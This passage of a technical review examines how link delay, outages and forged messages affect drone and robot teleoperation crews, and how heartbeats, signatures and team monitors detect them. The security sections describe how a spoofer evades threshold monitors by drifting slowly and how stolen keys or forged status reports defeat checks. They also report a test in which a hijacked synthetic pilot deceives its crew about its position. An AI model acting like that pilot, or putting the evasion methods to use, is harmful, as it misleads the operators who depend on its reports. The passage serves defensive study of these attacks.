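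For a slower task, a longer delay may not measurably reduce performance. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), three operators used a robot to steer a guidewire, a thin wire threaded through blood vessels. They reached the target in 53 of 54 attempts, and a robot malfunction caused the only failure. In the condition with the longest delay, commands typically took 392 milliseconds to arrive and video took 523, or nearly a second in total. The median time to reach the target in that condition was 107 seconds, compared with 126 seconds when the operators controlled the robot locally. Delay is unlikely to have helped, so the difference probably comes from practice or chance. With only three operators, the experiment could also have missed a moderate slowdown.

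Delay affects the three-seat drone crew more like the guidewire operators than the fighter pilots, as long as people send targets and altitudes to the drone instead of flying it by hand. At 200 knots, the drone travels about 340 feet during a one-second delay, which hardly matters when the target radius is five nautical miles. If someone on the ground had to fly it with a stick, the same delay could make it very hard to control.

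### Missing messages and outages

The experiments described so far delayed messages but didn't deliberately drop any. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh, 2026) tested delay, packet loss and complete outages separately. Fifteen engineering students used a surgeon's console to control a simulated two-armed robot. In each transfer, they picked up a peg with one arm, passed it to the other in mid-air and placed it on a pole. Each student attempted 72 transfers. The researchers disrupted the commands but not the video. On a normal link, a transfer took 22.1 seconds on average.

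| Problem with the link | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet loss (10%, 30%, 50%) | 24.4 s | 26.6 s | 36.2 s |
| Delay (100, 300, 500 milliseconds) | 27.1 s | 34.1 s | 47.9 s |
| Outages (10%, 30%, 50% loss) | 28.9 s | 47.4 s | 64.3 s |

Severe packet loss and severe outages each removed about half of the commands, but a transfer took 64% longer with packet loss and 191% longer with outages. The console sent about 1,000 commands a second, so the robot soon received another command after a short burst of losses, whereas an outage could last up to two seconds. As with age of information, the length of the gaps mattered more than the share of messages lost.

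The students also had to repeat movements that were lost on the link. Each command specified how far the robot should move from its current position, so when a command was lost, the robot missed that part of the movement. The students' hands traveled further than the robot's arms, and they had to press a pedal to reposition their hands. They pressed it nine times per trial on a normal link, 23 times with severe packet loss and 25 times with severe outages. With a 500-millisecond delay, which loses no commands, they pressed it only 11 times. If the console had sent positions instead of changes in position, the next command to arrive would have made up for the missing ones. Relative commands to a drone therefore cause problems when they are lost as well as when they are repeated.

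Operators were slowest with severe outages but made more mistakes with a 500-millisecond delay. The researchers counted 75 recoverable errors, such as collisions and dropped pegs, with the delay, 37 with severe outages, and about 14 on a normal link for the same number of transfers. One likely reason the delay caused more errors than severe outages is that the robot stays still during an outage, whereas with a delay it carries out every command, including those the operator has already recognized as mistakes. Medium outages led to 67 errors. They were shorter than severe outages but harder to predict, which the researchers think made it difficult for operators to plan their movements.

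Permanent failures, such as a peg the robot could no longer pick up, were less common. There were seven in 90 transfers with a 500-millisecond delay and two in 89 with severe outages, which is too small a difference to show that delay is more dangerous than outages. The students were not surgeons, and a dropped peg doesn't reliably indicate how much a mistake could harm a patient.

In practice, a bad link usually degrades the video as well as the commands. *TeleSim* (2025) reports 300 trials of fine manipulation at three levels of network quality. The success rate fell from 92% at the best level to 28% at the worst, and the time to complete the task more than tripled. Video quality also fell sharply, so the trials can't separate the effect of poor video from that of late or missing messages. The results suggest that the peg experiment, which used clean video, could underestimate the effect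 of a bad link.

### The route that messages take

In a multi-vehicle team, a message may have to pass through some vehicles to reach others, and each relay can add a delay. Southern (2010) simulated this at MIT in *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments*. The planning software is long out of date, but delays still add up across relays in the same way.

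In Southern's ten-minute missions, four uncrewed vehicles searched for ten moving targets. They had to keep track of any that were hostile or unidentified, and an armed vehicle had to destroy the hostile ones. A ground station created the tasks, an operator approved them, and the vehicles agreed among themselves which vehicle would do each task. Southern replaced the operator with a model based on an earlier experiment, in which 30 people had used the system over a perfect link. The model took an average of 6.8 seconds to identify a target and 5.2 seconds to review a plan, and it changed about a third of the plans. The model allowed Southern to run 3,780 missions, far more than would have been possible with real operators.

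Southern compared three networks, each with the ground station and the four vehicles as members:

- In the fully connected network, every member could send messages directly to every other.
- In the groups network, the vehicles formed two pairs. Each vehicle had a direct link to its partner and to the ground station, but the pairs could reach each other only through the ground station.
- In the round-robin network, the members formed a ring, and each could send messages only to the next one.

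Every link had the same delay, between 0 and 10 seconds. In the ring, a message and its reply always cross five links in total, which takes 50 seconds at the longest delay. In the fully connected network, they cross two links, which takes 20 seconds.

| Measure | Increasing the delay from 0 to 10 seconds | Using the ring instead of the fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Area searched | Down 2 to 4 percentage points | No significant effect |
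| Targets found | Down 2 to 4 points | No significant effect |
| Time that targets were tracked | Down about 4 points in the two better-connected networks and 15 in the ring | Down about 4 points on average |
| Hostile targets destroyed | Down about 15 points on average | Down 8 to 9 points on average |

Search performance fell slightly with the first few seconds of delay, and longer delays did not reduce it significantly further. Southern suggests that vehicles close to each other can avoid searching the same ground only if they exchange positions promptly, and that they lose this advantage as soon as there is a delay. Each vehicle can still search alone, which it does whenever it has no other task, and unsearched ground can still be searched a minute later.

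To keep track of a target, a vehicle has to return before the target has moved too far to find again, so a late instruction can mean that no vehicle arrives in time. Destroying a target takes a longer chain of messages. A vehicle reports the target, the operator identifies it and approves a plan, the vehicles agree on which of them will go, and the operator confirms the attack when the armed vehicle arrives. If the team loses track of the target before then, it has to find the target again. In the ring with a 10-second delay, the first report alone could take 40 seconds to reach the ground station. On average, the team destroyed about 28% of hostile targets in the fully connected network and just under 20% in the ring.

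The groups network had only 12 of the 20 possible one-way links, but it performed about as well as the fully connected one on every measure. Southern attributes this partly to the direct link that every vehicle kept to the ground station. The number of working links can therefore be a poor guide to how much a team's performance will drop. The simulation tested only three layouts, so it can't show which links a team could safely lose. Its links also never dropped a message or failed during a mission, so a sparse network could reduce performance only by adding delay.

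Southern also tested whether the operator could make up for a bad link by replanning more often. The software prompted the modelled operator to review the plan at intervals of 30 to 120 seconds. Frequent reviews didn't help significantly more when delays were long (p = 0.40) or when the team used the ring (p = 0.56). Replanning every 30 seconds instead of every 120 improved tracking by about three percentage points on average, but it reduced the area searched by about six, because the vehicles spent less time on background search. Neither effect depended significantly on the state of the link.

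One reason may be that a new plan has to cross the same slow link as the old one. But the modelled operator also behaved as if the link were perfect, never waiting for a late report or choosing a better moment to replan. The result is evidence against replanning more often on a fixed schedule, but it is weak evidence of how well a person who knew the link was slow could perform.

### Operators who share robots

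People change their behavior on a bad link. In *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli, 2021), people used a group of simulated robots to move objects to a goal while the screen froze for up to 2.5 seconds between updates. Twenty operators first worked alone. They took about as many actions with long gaps as with short ones but waited longer between actions, much as in move-and-wait. When the gaps were one second or longer, they took significantly longer to finish than with a smooth picture. Two gave up on a session when the gaps reached 2 to 2.5 seconds.

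The same people then worked in ten pairs, with gaps of either 0.25 or 2.25 seconds, which add about 0.13 and 1.13 seconds to the average age of the picture. Pairs tended to finish fastest when both members had the short gap and slowest when both had the long one, with mixed pairs in between. Patel and colleagues report these results as rankings, which don't show how much time the pairs lost.

In mixed pairs, the operator with the long gap trusted the system less and knew less about what the robots were doing. There was no significant difference in how well the two members understood each other's intentions and actions, probably because they could talk over a voice line without gaps. An operator with a poor view of the robots can therefore know less about them and still coordinate well with a teammate. The results might have been quite different if the voice line had also failed.

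Ten of the 20 operators preferred to have the better picture themselves, and five wanted their teammate to have it. Four preferred equal conditions even if both pictures were poor, and one liked the long gap because it gave more time to think. Both members of each pair had the same job, so the experiment can't show whether a drone crew with limited capacity should favor the navigator or the photographer.

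### What the machine does in the meantime

A machine that can work without fresh instructions loses less performance during an outage, but only if it does the work well. *TEAR* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2026) compared remote control by a person with control by an AI model that ran on the robot's side of the link. A robot arm had to place oranges on a plate in simulation and toy ducks on a plate in the real world. The link changed every eight seconds between good, poor and very bad settings, and at the worst setting no commands got through. A third method, which switched between the person and the model, succeeded 30 to 40 percentage points more often than the model alone. Each method had ten trials in simulation and ten in the real world, so the difference was three or four successes in each.

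That brought it close to the success rate of the person alone, while using the person for only about 20% to 27% of the control steps. The person alone did well even though the link kept failing, probably because the task could wait. When commands stopped, the real arm held its last position and the ducks stayed where they were, so the person could continue once the link came back. Holding still works well for an arm beside a plate, and a drone can do something similar by circling at a safe height, but waiting like this would not have helped Southern's vehicles while they were tracking a moving target.

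Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, studied an outage with real robots and people who had never worked with them before. Twenty members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter each searched a large room for imaginary gas leaks with two wheeled robots, which hidden experimenters drove. Participants used a tablet to scan ten codes, five of which also needed a robot to come and inspect the pipe. For half of the participants, the robots stopped answering calls between the third and sixth minutes and continued along their planned routes.

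| Average per participant | Full communications | Three-minute outage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the blue robot | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Messages to the red robot | 5.1 | 17.3 |
| Tasks shared with the blue robot | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Tasks shared with the red robot | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Scans done alone | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Length of the mission | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |

The outage sharply increased the number of messages but had no significant effect on the number of shared tasks completed. Longer missions produced some of the extra messages, but most came from participants messaging more often. They sent the two robots about 2.0 messages a minute with full communications and 4.2 with the outage. Some kept pressing the button while they waited, many first tried the other robot, and others continued their own scans and came back later.

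The unchanged number of shared tasks completed understates the outage's effect. Participants with full communications completed 4.9 of the five shared tasks on average, so there was almost no room to do better. The missions also had no time limit, so participants who lost contact could finish the tasks after it returned. Their missions took 35% longer, and they completed about a third fewer shared tasks per minute. They also trusted the robots less at the end than the other group did. During the outage, the tablet displayed "Robot is unavailable", and some participants took this to mean that the robots were being rude or selfish.

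A drone crew has a fixed amount of time, so a bad link would make it more likely to miss targets. A crew that normally photographs 15 targets in 40 minutes spends 2 minutes 40 seconds on each. If a bad link made every target take 35% longer, the crew would need 3 minutes 36 seconds for each and would photograph only 11. It could avoid much of that loss by sending instructions early. A pilot that already has the restrictions for the next three targets can keep working through an eight-minute outage, provided that the restrictions don't change and the drone can take and check its own photographs. If the photographer on the ground has to approve each picture, the drone will have to wait at the first target, however many instructions it has.

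## How can a team recognise a lost link or a false message?

A drone crew can work around a bad link only after someone notices it. People often notice late, because an old position looks the same on a map as a current one. Software can detect the problem sooner if messages carry a little extra information.

### Timestamps, sequence numbers, acknowledgements and heartbeats

A timestamp records when the sender created a message, so the receiver can work out the message's age if the two clocks agree. Timestamps are especially useful when a link recovers. During a test flight in *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026), the data rate swung between almost zero and about 35 megabits per second because delayed packets collected in a buffer and then arrived together. Without timestamps, a navigator who receives a minute's worth of position reports in one second could mistake the burst for a healthy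 link.

Sequence numbers reveal missing messages. If number 41 arrives and then number 45, the receiver has missed three. MAVLink's *Packet Loss Calculation*, part of the documentation for a widely used drone messaging standard, describes a counter that returns to zero after 255, so an outage that removes exactly 256 messages leaves no gap in the numbering. The loss count can also include messages that were never lost, for example when a computer aboard the drone sends some messages elsewhere. A gap appears only when a later message arrives, so sequence numbers can't reveal an outage while it lasts.

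An acknowledgement confirms that a command arrived, but the drone may still not have carried it out. ArduPilot's *mavlink basics*, a guide from an open-source autopilot project, notes that ground stations must often check the vehicle's state to find out. If every command has its own number, the pilot can ignore repeats, so even a relative command such as "descend 500 feet" is safe to send twice.

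A heartbeat is a short message that a machine sends at regular intervals even when it has nothing to report. The receiver restarts a timer at each heartbeat and raises an alarm if the timer runs out. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) describes the usual cycle, in which the receiver suspects a silent machine, withdraws the suspicion if a message arrives, and may then allow that machine more time. According to MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, drones on radio links typically send one heartbeat a second, and the receiver treats the other side as disconnected after four or five missed heartbeats.

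### How long to wait before raising an alarm

A short timeout catches failures quickly but causes more false alarms. Suppose a link loses each heartbeat independently with probability p, and the alarm sounds after k misses in a row. A false alarm then needs one heartbeat that arrives followed by k that don't. With n heartbeats an hour,

false alarms per hour = n(1 − p)pᵏ.

If a link sends one heartbeat a second and 20% are lost, an alarm that sounds after three consecutive misses will give 3,600 × 0.8 × 0.2³ = 23 false alarms an hour. An alarm that sounds after five gives about one an hour, so waiting two more seconds removes 96% of the false alarms.

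Jamming breaks the assumption of independence. In the Gilbert-Elliott model of bursty losses, suppose every heartbeat arrives in the good state and none in the bad. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) gives the chance of switching from good to bad at each step as

L / (B(1 − L)),

where L is the average loss and B is the average length of a burst. *CC-OPI* (2026), a simulation of drone swarms, uses bursts that average five seconds. With that length and 20% loss, the chance is 5% a second, and about 144 outages begin every hour. Of these, 64% last for at least three heartbeats and 41% for at least five.

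| Misses before the alarm | Alarms per hour, independent losses | Alarms per hour, five-second bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 | 92 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 59 |
| 23 | Practically none | 1.1 |

To get back to about one alarm an hour, the crew would have to wait for 23 misses, and a drone flying at 200 knots covers 1.3 nautical miles in that time. The extra alarms are correct if the crew takes them to mean that the link is down, because it was down for several seconds each time. They are false if the crew takes them to mean that something is wrong with the drone.

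More frequent heartbeats help much less when losses come in bursts. With ten heartbeats a second and independent losses, an alarm set to sound after ten consecutive misses would take only a second and would give a false alarm about once in two weeks. But a five-second outage removes 50 heartbeats and triggers the alarm every time. Sending duplicate messages has the same weakness. In *AgentComm-Bench* (2026), a method that did this completed 21.9% of simulated waypoints at 80% independent loss, but 17.5% when the same average loss came in bursts, because a burst often removed both copies.

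*Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini, 2026) compared 13 failure detectors on computers in Sweden, Poland and Belgium, using 24 hours of network traffic for each setting. When a detector had to notice a crash within 100 milliseconds, sending 100 heartbeats a second instead of 10 cut the lowest achievable rate of false suspicions by 99%. When the limit was 500 milliseconds, the extra heartbeats brought no improvement. At 100 heartbeats a second, extending the limit from 500 milliseconds to two seconds cut the lowest achievable rate of false suspicions by a factor of about 15.

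No detector was best in every setting. At a limit of 500 milliseconds, Wang and colleagues most often selected one that sets its timeout from two records of past arrivals, a short one that reacts to sudden changes and a long one that preserves the normal pattern. This suits a link whose delay varies, but a jammer could probably lengthen the timeout by increasing the delay gradually.

In one recording, a computer that had not crashed went silent once for 219.7 seconds. This counted as only one false alarm, but it made up most of the time that the best detectors were wrong. Counting false alarms can therefore hide how long they last. These computers used ordinary internet connections, so a drone crew under jamming should expect long gaps more often.

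The best timeout also depends on what the drone does while it waits. PX4, another open-source autopilot, has separate timeouts for manual control and for the data link, according to its guide *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. The manual one has to be short because the vehicle keeps following the operator's last stick position until the timeout expires. By default, the drone then holds for a set time before taking more drastic action, such as flying home. A false alarm that causes only a brief hold does little harm, so the timeout before the hold can be short and the wait before further action can be longer.

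Several receivers can also combine their reports of a silent teammate. In *Lifeguard* (2017), a method for groups of computers, a computer that suspects another has failed waits for a long timeout before declaring the failure, but the timeout shrinks as other computers independently report the same silence. If a computer is slow to process its messages, its timeout stays long, since the fault may be its own. A navigator and photographer who share one radio would gain little from this method, because a fault in that radio would make both suspect the pilot at once.

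### What silence can mean

Even a perfectly chosen timeout shows only that no message has arrived. The link may be cut, or the agent may have failed, be busy or be deliberately keeping radio silence. Other evidence can help distinguish these cases.

| Cause | Evidence during the silence | Evidence after contact returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cut link | The agent answers over a second link, or other devices on the same channel also go quiet | Sequence numbers have moved on |
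| Failed agent | Other equipment aboard answers over the same link | Sequence numbers have restarted, or the agent's log has a gap |
| Busy agent | Heartbeats continue while replies are late | Replies to the old requests arrive |
| Radio silence | The plan calls for it, and radar shows the drone on its route | The agent calls at the agreed time |

Numbering an agent's messages can help the crew explain a silence, but only once messages resume. Suppose the last message before the silence was number 40. If the next to arrive is number 100, the agent kept sending and the link lost 59 messages. If it is number 41, the agent almost certainly sent nothing during the silence. If it is number 1, the agent has probably restarted. But if the drone has crashed, every device aboard goes quiet on every link, and the crew can't distinguish this from wide jamming without evidence from radar, another aircraft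 or a missed rendezvous.

A heartbeat also has to come from the part of the machine it reports on. MAVLink's rules forbid a component in a faulted state from sending one, and warn against producing heartbeats in a separate process that has no information about the rest of the component. Otherwise the planning software could freeze while heartbeats continued on time. A relay computer aboard the drone can likewise keep a connection open after the flight controller has shut down. Even a properly built heartbeat shows only that the agent is running, so an agent that has misunderstood an altitude restriction will still send heartbeats on time.

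Full radio silence stops the heartbeats too, so the crew needs to agree on a schedule beforehand. If the pilot will be silent from 14:00 to 14:20, a missing heartbeat at 14:10 is expected, but a missing call at 14:20 is a reason to act. However, a failure at 14:01 can go unnoticed for 19 minutes.

One-way cuts are harder to notice from the side that can still receive. If the pilot's heartbeats reach the ground but nothing from the ground reaches the pilot, the navigator's timer never runs out. The pilot can detect the cut, but the navigator keeps sending commands that the pilot can't receive. *Reliability of Wi-Fi, LTE, and 5G-Based UAV RC Links in ISM Bands* (2025) describes how interference can differ between the two directions of a drone's control link, so a one-way cut can happen without an attack.

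A simple remedy is for each heartbeat to include the number of the last heartbeat received from the other side. If the ground has just sent number 500 and the pilot's heartbeats still contain number 440, the navigator can tell that nothing has reached the pilot for a minute. The check has to cover each pair of teammates. In the cut that the Arizona State researchers staged, only the photographer's messages failed to reach the pilot, so a single check between the ground station and the drone could have shown a healthy link.

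### Altered and forged messages

A checksum is a short number calculated from the contents of a message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. The two-byte checksum that ArduPilot describes has 65,536 possible values, so roughly one randomly damaged message in 65,536 would get through. A checksum doesn't stop an attacker, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match.

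The sender and receiver need a shared secret to stop an attacker from passing off false messages as real. In MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the sender runs the message, a timestamp and a 32-byte secret key through a hash function, a calculation that is very hard to reverse, and attaches the first 48 bits of the result as a signature. The receiver has the same key and repeats the calculation to check the signature. An attacker without the key would have to guess the signature from about 281 trillion possible values.

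An attacker could still record a signed command and send it again later. To prevent this, the receiver rejects any message whose timestamp is older than that of the last message it accepted from the same sender on the same link. This rule also stops a delayed, mistaken message from overriding a correction that arrived first. But it makes the pilot discard late messages that would still have been useful, such as a restriction for the next waypoint, so the navigator has to send those again.

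This protection depends on keeping the key secret. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* warns that anyone with physical access to the drone's memory card can read or change the key, so whoever recovers a crashed drone may be able to sign messages that the rest of the team accepts. Disconnecting the battery, the usual way to switch off such a drone, also typically resets its stored time to when someone last installed a key. Until the drone gets the correct time, perhaps from satellite signals, it may accept recordings of old messages.

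MAVLink also exempts the radio's reports about its own status from signature checks, so an attacker could forge a report of good reception to hide jamming. Messages with bad signatures can still be useful. If a lost drone's key has become corrupted, the ground station could display the drone's reported position and mark it as untrusted.

### False content from a trusted sender

A valid signature shows that the sender had the key, but the message can still be false. An honest pilot misled by fake satellite signals will sign and send the wrong position. Authenticating the satellite signals doesn't fully solve this, because an attacker can rebroadcast genuine signals. *MIXED-SENSE* (2024) emulated such an attack and used a separate network of four cameras to track a drone, so that software could compare its tracked position with the one it reported.

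The crew can also compare each report with what the drone could physically have done. At 200 knots it moves about 100 metres a second, so a reported jump of a kilometre in one second must be wrong. But an attacker can stay below any such limit by shifting the false position gradually. An extra metre each second adds up to an error of 600 metres after ten minutes. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), such spoofing can pass for natural drift and go undetected by monitors that rely on a threshold. Comparing the reported position with a landmark in the photographer's picture would be a better check, because the spoofed signal can't alter the picture.

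Automatic checks of this kind still miss many attacks. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), standard detectors, which compare measurements with a model's predictions, catch 35% to 75% of false-data attacks in typical robotic settings when the false-alarm rate is 5%. If those rates applied to each message and one message in 1,000 were false, a detector checking 100,000 messages would catch 35 to 75 of the 100 false ones and raise about 5,000 false alarms. At most 1.5% of its alarms would be real. An alarm could prompt a second check, but a crew that stopped work at every alarm would get little done.

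False data can also make a teammate that reports correctly look like the source of the problem. *A Data-Driven Framework for Online Mitigation of False Data Injection Signals* (2025) simulated four robots in formation and corrupted the position that the second robot received from the first. The second robot left its course, and the third and fourth followed because they relied on its correctly reported position. When software estimated the false signal and corrected for it as the robots moved, all four stayed close to their planned paths. Someone watching the uncorrected formation might have blamed the second robot, although the attack was on its link from the first.

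The survey of drone traffic also suggests comparing observations from several drones. This works only if their errors are independent. If three observers are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If one spoofer misleads all three, the vote is wrong too. People who share an AI adviser have the same problem. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), a virtual-reality study of drone teams, points out that wrong advice from an AI can bias every member at once and make a wrong group decision more likely. It proposes using operators' brain signals to protect the team's decisions.

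A team can also test its own members. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) adds "bait tasks" to the work of a team of people, AI agents and ground robots to expose a member that an attacker has compromised. In a drone crew, the navigator might ask for a report on a site whose appearance the crew already knows. A wrong answer would be suspicious, though it could also be an honest mistake. The test takes up flying time, and a hijacked pilot that behaves normally until the critical moment would pass it.

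### How drone crews coped with failures and an attack

In the Arizona State experiments, people had to detect false or missing information themselves. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarizes three of these experiments, all with the three-seat drone crew.

In the first experiment, all 20 crews had a human pilot, but the researchers told half the crews that the pilot was software. The crews told this planned less and photographed targets less efficiently than the others. In the second experiment, ten crews had a real software pilot, ten had a novice human, and ten had an experienced experimenter who followed a script and asked for information at set times. The crews with software overcame as many unexpected events as those with a novice, and the crews with the experimenter overcame more. Asking at set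 times may help partly because it makes a missing message obvious.

The third experiment is the one with ten missions. Display faults removed or corrupted information such as the distance to the next waypoint. In agent faults, the pilot misunderstood its teammates or failed to anticipate what they needed. In the cyberattack, the pilot flew to a site that the crew knew to be dangerous while claiming to be somewhere else. The shares in the table come from Cooke's 2019 keynote slides, *Human-Autonomy Teaming: Can Autonomy be a Good Team Player?*

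| Failure | When crews faced it | Share overcome | Change over the missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display fault | Once in each of missions 2 to 10 | 65% | Rose |
| Agent fault | Once in each of missions 2 to 10 | 64% | Fell |
| Cyberattack | Once, in the last ten minutes of mission 10 | 41% | Not applicable |

The slides give these results for 22 crews, which would mean nine overcame the attack. The paper reports 20 crews, possibly because the researchers left two out of some analyses. With so few crews and only one attack each, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 23% and 61%. The attack also came at the end of the hardest mission, after two other failures and with no chance to practice, so the low success rate doesn't show that deception alone made the attack harder to overcome.

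Crews had similar average success with display and agent faults, but over time their success rose for display faults and fell for agent faults. One reason may be that a missing number is easier to recognise than odd behaviour by the pilot. Cooke suggests that the response to agent faults may depend more on attitude and trust, and crews' trust in the pilot did fall over time. The order of the faults could also have contributed. Of the three types of agent fault, the first appeared only in missions 2 and 6, while the third appeared in missions 4, 8 and 10. If the third type was harder, success would have fallen even if the crews had not become worse at handling faults.

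Demir, McNeese and Cooke also contrast two crews in the final mission. In the crew that photographed targets efficiently, all three members sent more messages during each failure, and the crew overcame every failure, including the attack. The other crew talked more during the display fault and solved it, but its navigator sent nothing during the agent fault. During the attack, its photographer either didn't anticipate what the others needed or didn't realise that anything was wrong.

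We can't conclude from two selected crews that more messages cause better detection, since a crew that has noticed a problem will naturally talk about it. Talking more with the hijacked pilot would not have been enough, because the pilot gave reassuring answers that the crew needed to check against information the pilot didn't control. On a real mission, the drone's position on the map might come from the same hijacked computer, so the map would match the pilot's false answers.

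## Can a monitor detect a struggling team in real time?

A heartbeat signal or a checksum can reveal a fault in the link, but not whether the crew is coping with it. Software could instead track the team's behavior, such as who messages whom and how the drone is moving, and raise an alarm when the pattern changes. Such monitors can often detect a change, but they are much worse at distinguishing a team in trouble from one that is adapting well. Most of the evidence comes from recordings that researchers analyzed after the mission.

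### How layered dynamics works

Grimm and colleagues analyzed their drone crews with layered dynamics, a method that treats the people, the controls and the aircraft as one system. Software records the state of 39 components in three layers once a second. The communication layer has nine components, which show who is sending messages to whom. The controls layer has 21, including the camera settings and the navigator's route planning. The vehicle layer has nine, including airspeed, which can be rising, falling, constant or in an alarm state. The software gives each second one label per layer and one for the whole system. Two seconds share a label only if every component is in the same state in both.

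*Modeling Human-Autonomy Team Coordination using Layered Dynamics* (Gorman, 2021) gives an example of a system with four components over six seconds. The labels for the system's state in each second are 48, 176, 2224, 2049, 129 and 129. The numbers only identify states, so their size has no meaning. The system was in five different states and stayed in the last one for two seconds.

Shannon entropy measures this variety:

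H = −Σ pₙ log₂ pₙ,

where pₙ is the share of the time that the system spends in state n. Entropy is zero if nothing changes, and it rises as the system moves through more states and divides its time more evenly among them. For Gorman's six seconds it is 2.25 bits. Grimm and colleagues calculated entropy over the latest 120 seconds and updated it every second. They call a rise in entropy reorganization, because they expect a team with an unusual problem to need a wider range of responses than usual.

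A second measure, novelty, is the gap between actual entropy and a forecast. To make the forecast, the software finds earlier moments when entropy was close to its present value, follows each forward for 20 seconds, and averages the results. An unexpected fall in entropy can produce the same gap as an unexpected rise, so a high novelty value doesn't show which has occurred.

For both measures, the researchers calculated three relaxation times, each in seconds from the start of the failure:

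- The initial time ends when the signal first crosses a limit for extreme values.
- The peak time ends when the signal reaches its most extreme value.
- The end time is the last moment at which the signal is still beyond the limit.

They interpret these as the time a crew takes to start changing how it works, to adapt fully, and to settle again. They expected crews with shorter times to perform better.

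### Why a cut can lower or raise entropy

Suppose a crew divides its messages equally among four routes: navigator to pilot, pilot to navigator, photographer to pilot, and pilot to photographer. The entropy of the messages is then 4 × ¼ × log₂4 = 2 bits. If the crew loses both routes between the photographer and the pilot, the other two each carry half the messages, and entropy falls to 1 bit just when the crew most needs to reorganize. If the navigator then starts relaying messages, the crew gains two routes, between the navigator and the photographer, and entropy rises again.

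The method labels every second, so silence also counts as a state, and the result depends on how much the crew communicates. In this example, each route normally carries three seconds of messages in two minutes.

| Crew | Seconds with a message | Entropy of the messages alone | Entropy including silent seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | 12 | 2.00 bits | 0.67 bits |
| Photographer and pilot cut off from each other | 6 | 1.00 bits | 0.34 bits |
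| Same cut, navigator relays messages both ways | 18 | 1.92 bits | 0.90 bits |
| Same cut, navigator and pilot send four times as many messages but leave the photographer out | 24 | 1.00 bits | 0.92 bits |

With silence included, the last two crews have nearly the same entropy, although one has solved the problem and the other hasn't. Grimm and colleagues used only the times when people sent and read messages, not the content, so their communication layer could not tell these crews apart. The vehicle and controls layers might, but only once the difference affected how the crews flew the drone or used the camera.

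The window also delays the signal. One minute after the cut, half of the window still covers normal flight, and the entropy of the messages has only fallen from 2 bits to 1.92. It takes the full two minutes to reach 1 bit, and in that time a drone at 200 knots covers more than six nautical miles. A shorter window would show the drop sooner but would also make the entropy fluctuate more in routine flight.

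A monitor on the ground would also need timestamps or heartbeats to tell steady flight from missing reports. If the drone's reports stop arriving, its recorded speed and altitude stop changing, so vehicle entropy falls even if the drone is climbing and turning.

### What the two experiments found

In the first experiment, the 22 crews faced three kinds of automation failure. The photographer lost the information about the target, the pilot lost the altitude and airspeed displays, or the pilot lost those displays along with the time, distance and bearing to the target. They also faced three kinds of autonomy failure. The pilot kept asking for information it had already received, left before the photographer could take the picture, or misread the required altitude and airspeed.

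Entropy was higher during failures than in routine flight, and higher during autonomy failures than during automation failures. The effect was modest, with the type of flight period accounting for about 7% of the relevant variation in entropy. The p-value of below 0.001 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the test treated 788 averages as separate observations when they came from only 22 crews and the whole-system averages reused data from the other three layers.

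Entropy rose by about the same amount in high-, medium- and low-performing crews (p = 0.92). A rise could therefore help to show that something unusual was happening, but its size did not show how well the crew was handling it.

In the second experiment, 30 crews faced automation failures, autonomy failures and four harder failures. Each crew faced each of the harder failures once. These were the hybrid of a display fault and an autonomy failure, the one-way communication cut, the cyberattack, and a power-down. In the power-down, the crew's screens went dark one after another over five and a half minutes and then restarted in reverse order.

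Entropy again rose during failures, by a similar amount in good and bad crews. In the mission with the communication cut, it was also above its routine level and didn't differ significantly between the cut and the hybrid failure.

Grimm and colleagues then correlated the relaxation times with the mission score, target processing efficiency, the overcome score and the ground truth resilience score. Two signals, four layers (counting the whole system as one), three relaxation times and four scores give 96 possible correlations for each kind of failure. A negative correlation means crews with shorter relaxation times tended to score higher.

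| Experiment and failure | Significant correlations | Strongest correlations, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| First, automation | 19 | Vehicle entropy with mission score, 0.21 |
| First, autonomy | 13 | Vehicle entropy with efficiency, −0.33; system entropy with efficiency, −0.27 |
| Second, automation | 3 | Vehicle entropy with efficiency, −0.29 |
| Second, autonomy | 5 | Vehicle novelty with mission score, 0.33; system entropy with mission score, 0.28 |
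| Second, hybrid | 12 | Communication novelty with efficiency, −0.52; vehicle and system entropy with mission score, both −0.37 |
| Second, communication cut | 0 | None |
| Second, power-down | 4 | System entropy with efficiency, −0.40; controls entropy with resilience score, −0.39 |
| Second, cyberattack | 17 | Vehicle entropy with mission score, −0.53; communication novelty with resilience score, 0.52; system novelty with failure overcome, −0.47 |

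The prediction held best in the hybrid failure and the cyberattack, where crews that reorganized quickly tended to do better. In the second experiment's autonomy failures, crews that reorganized more slowly had higher mission scores. Grimm and colleagues suggest that this is because the mission score covers the whole flight, not just the failure. The layer with the strongest correlation also changed from one failure to another, and they concede that no simple law predicts which layer it will be. A designer would therefore not know in advance which layer to monitor.

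No relaxation time correlated significantly with any score for the communication cut, the failure closest to this report's subject. This is weak evidence that no relationship exists. With 30 crews, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.49, but only about a 36% chance of detecting one of 0.3. It would probably have detected a relationship as strong as the largest one in the hybrid failure, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

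### Do the correlations support an alarm?

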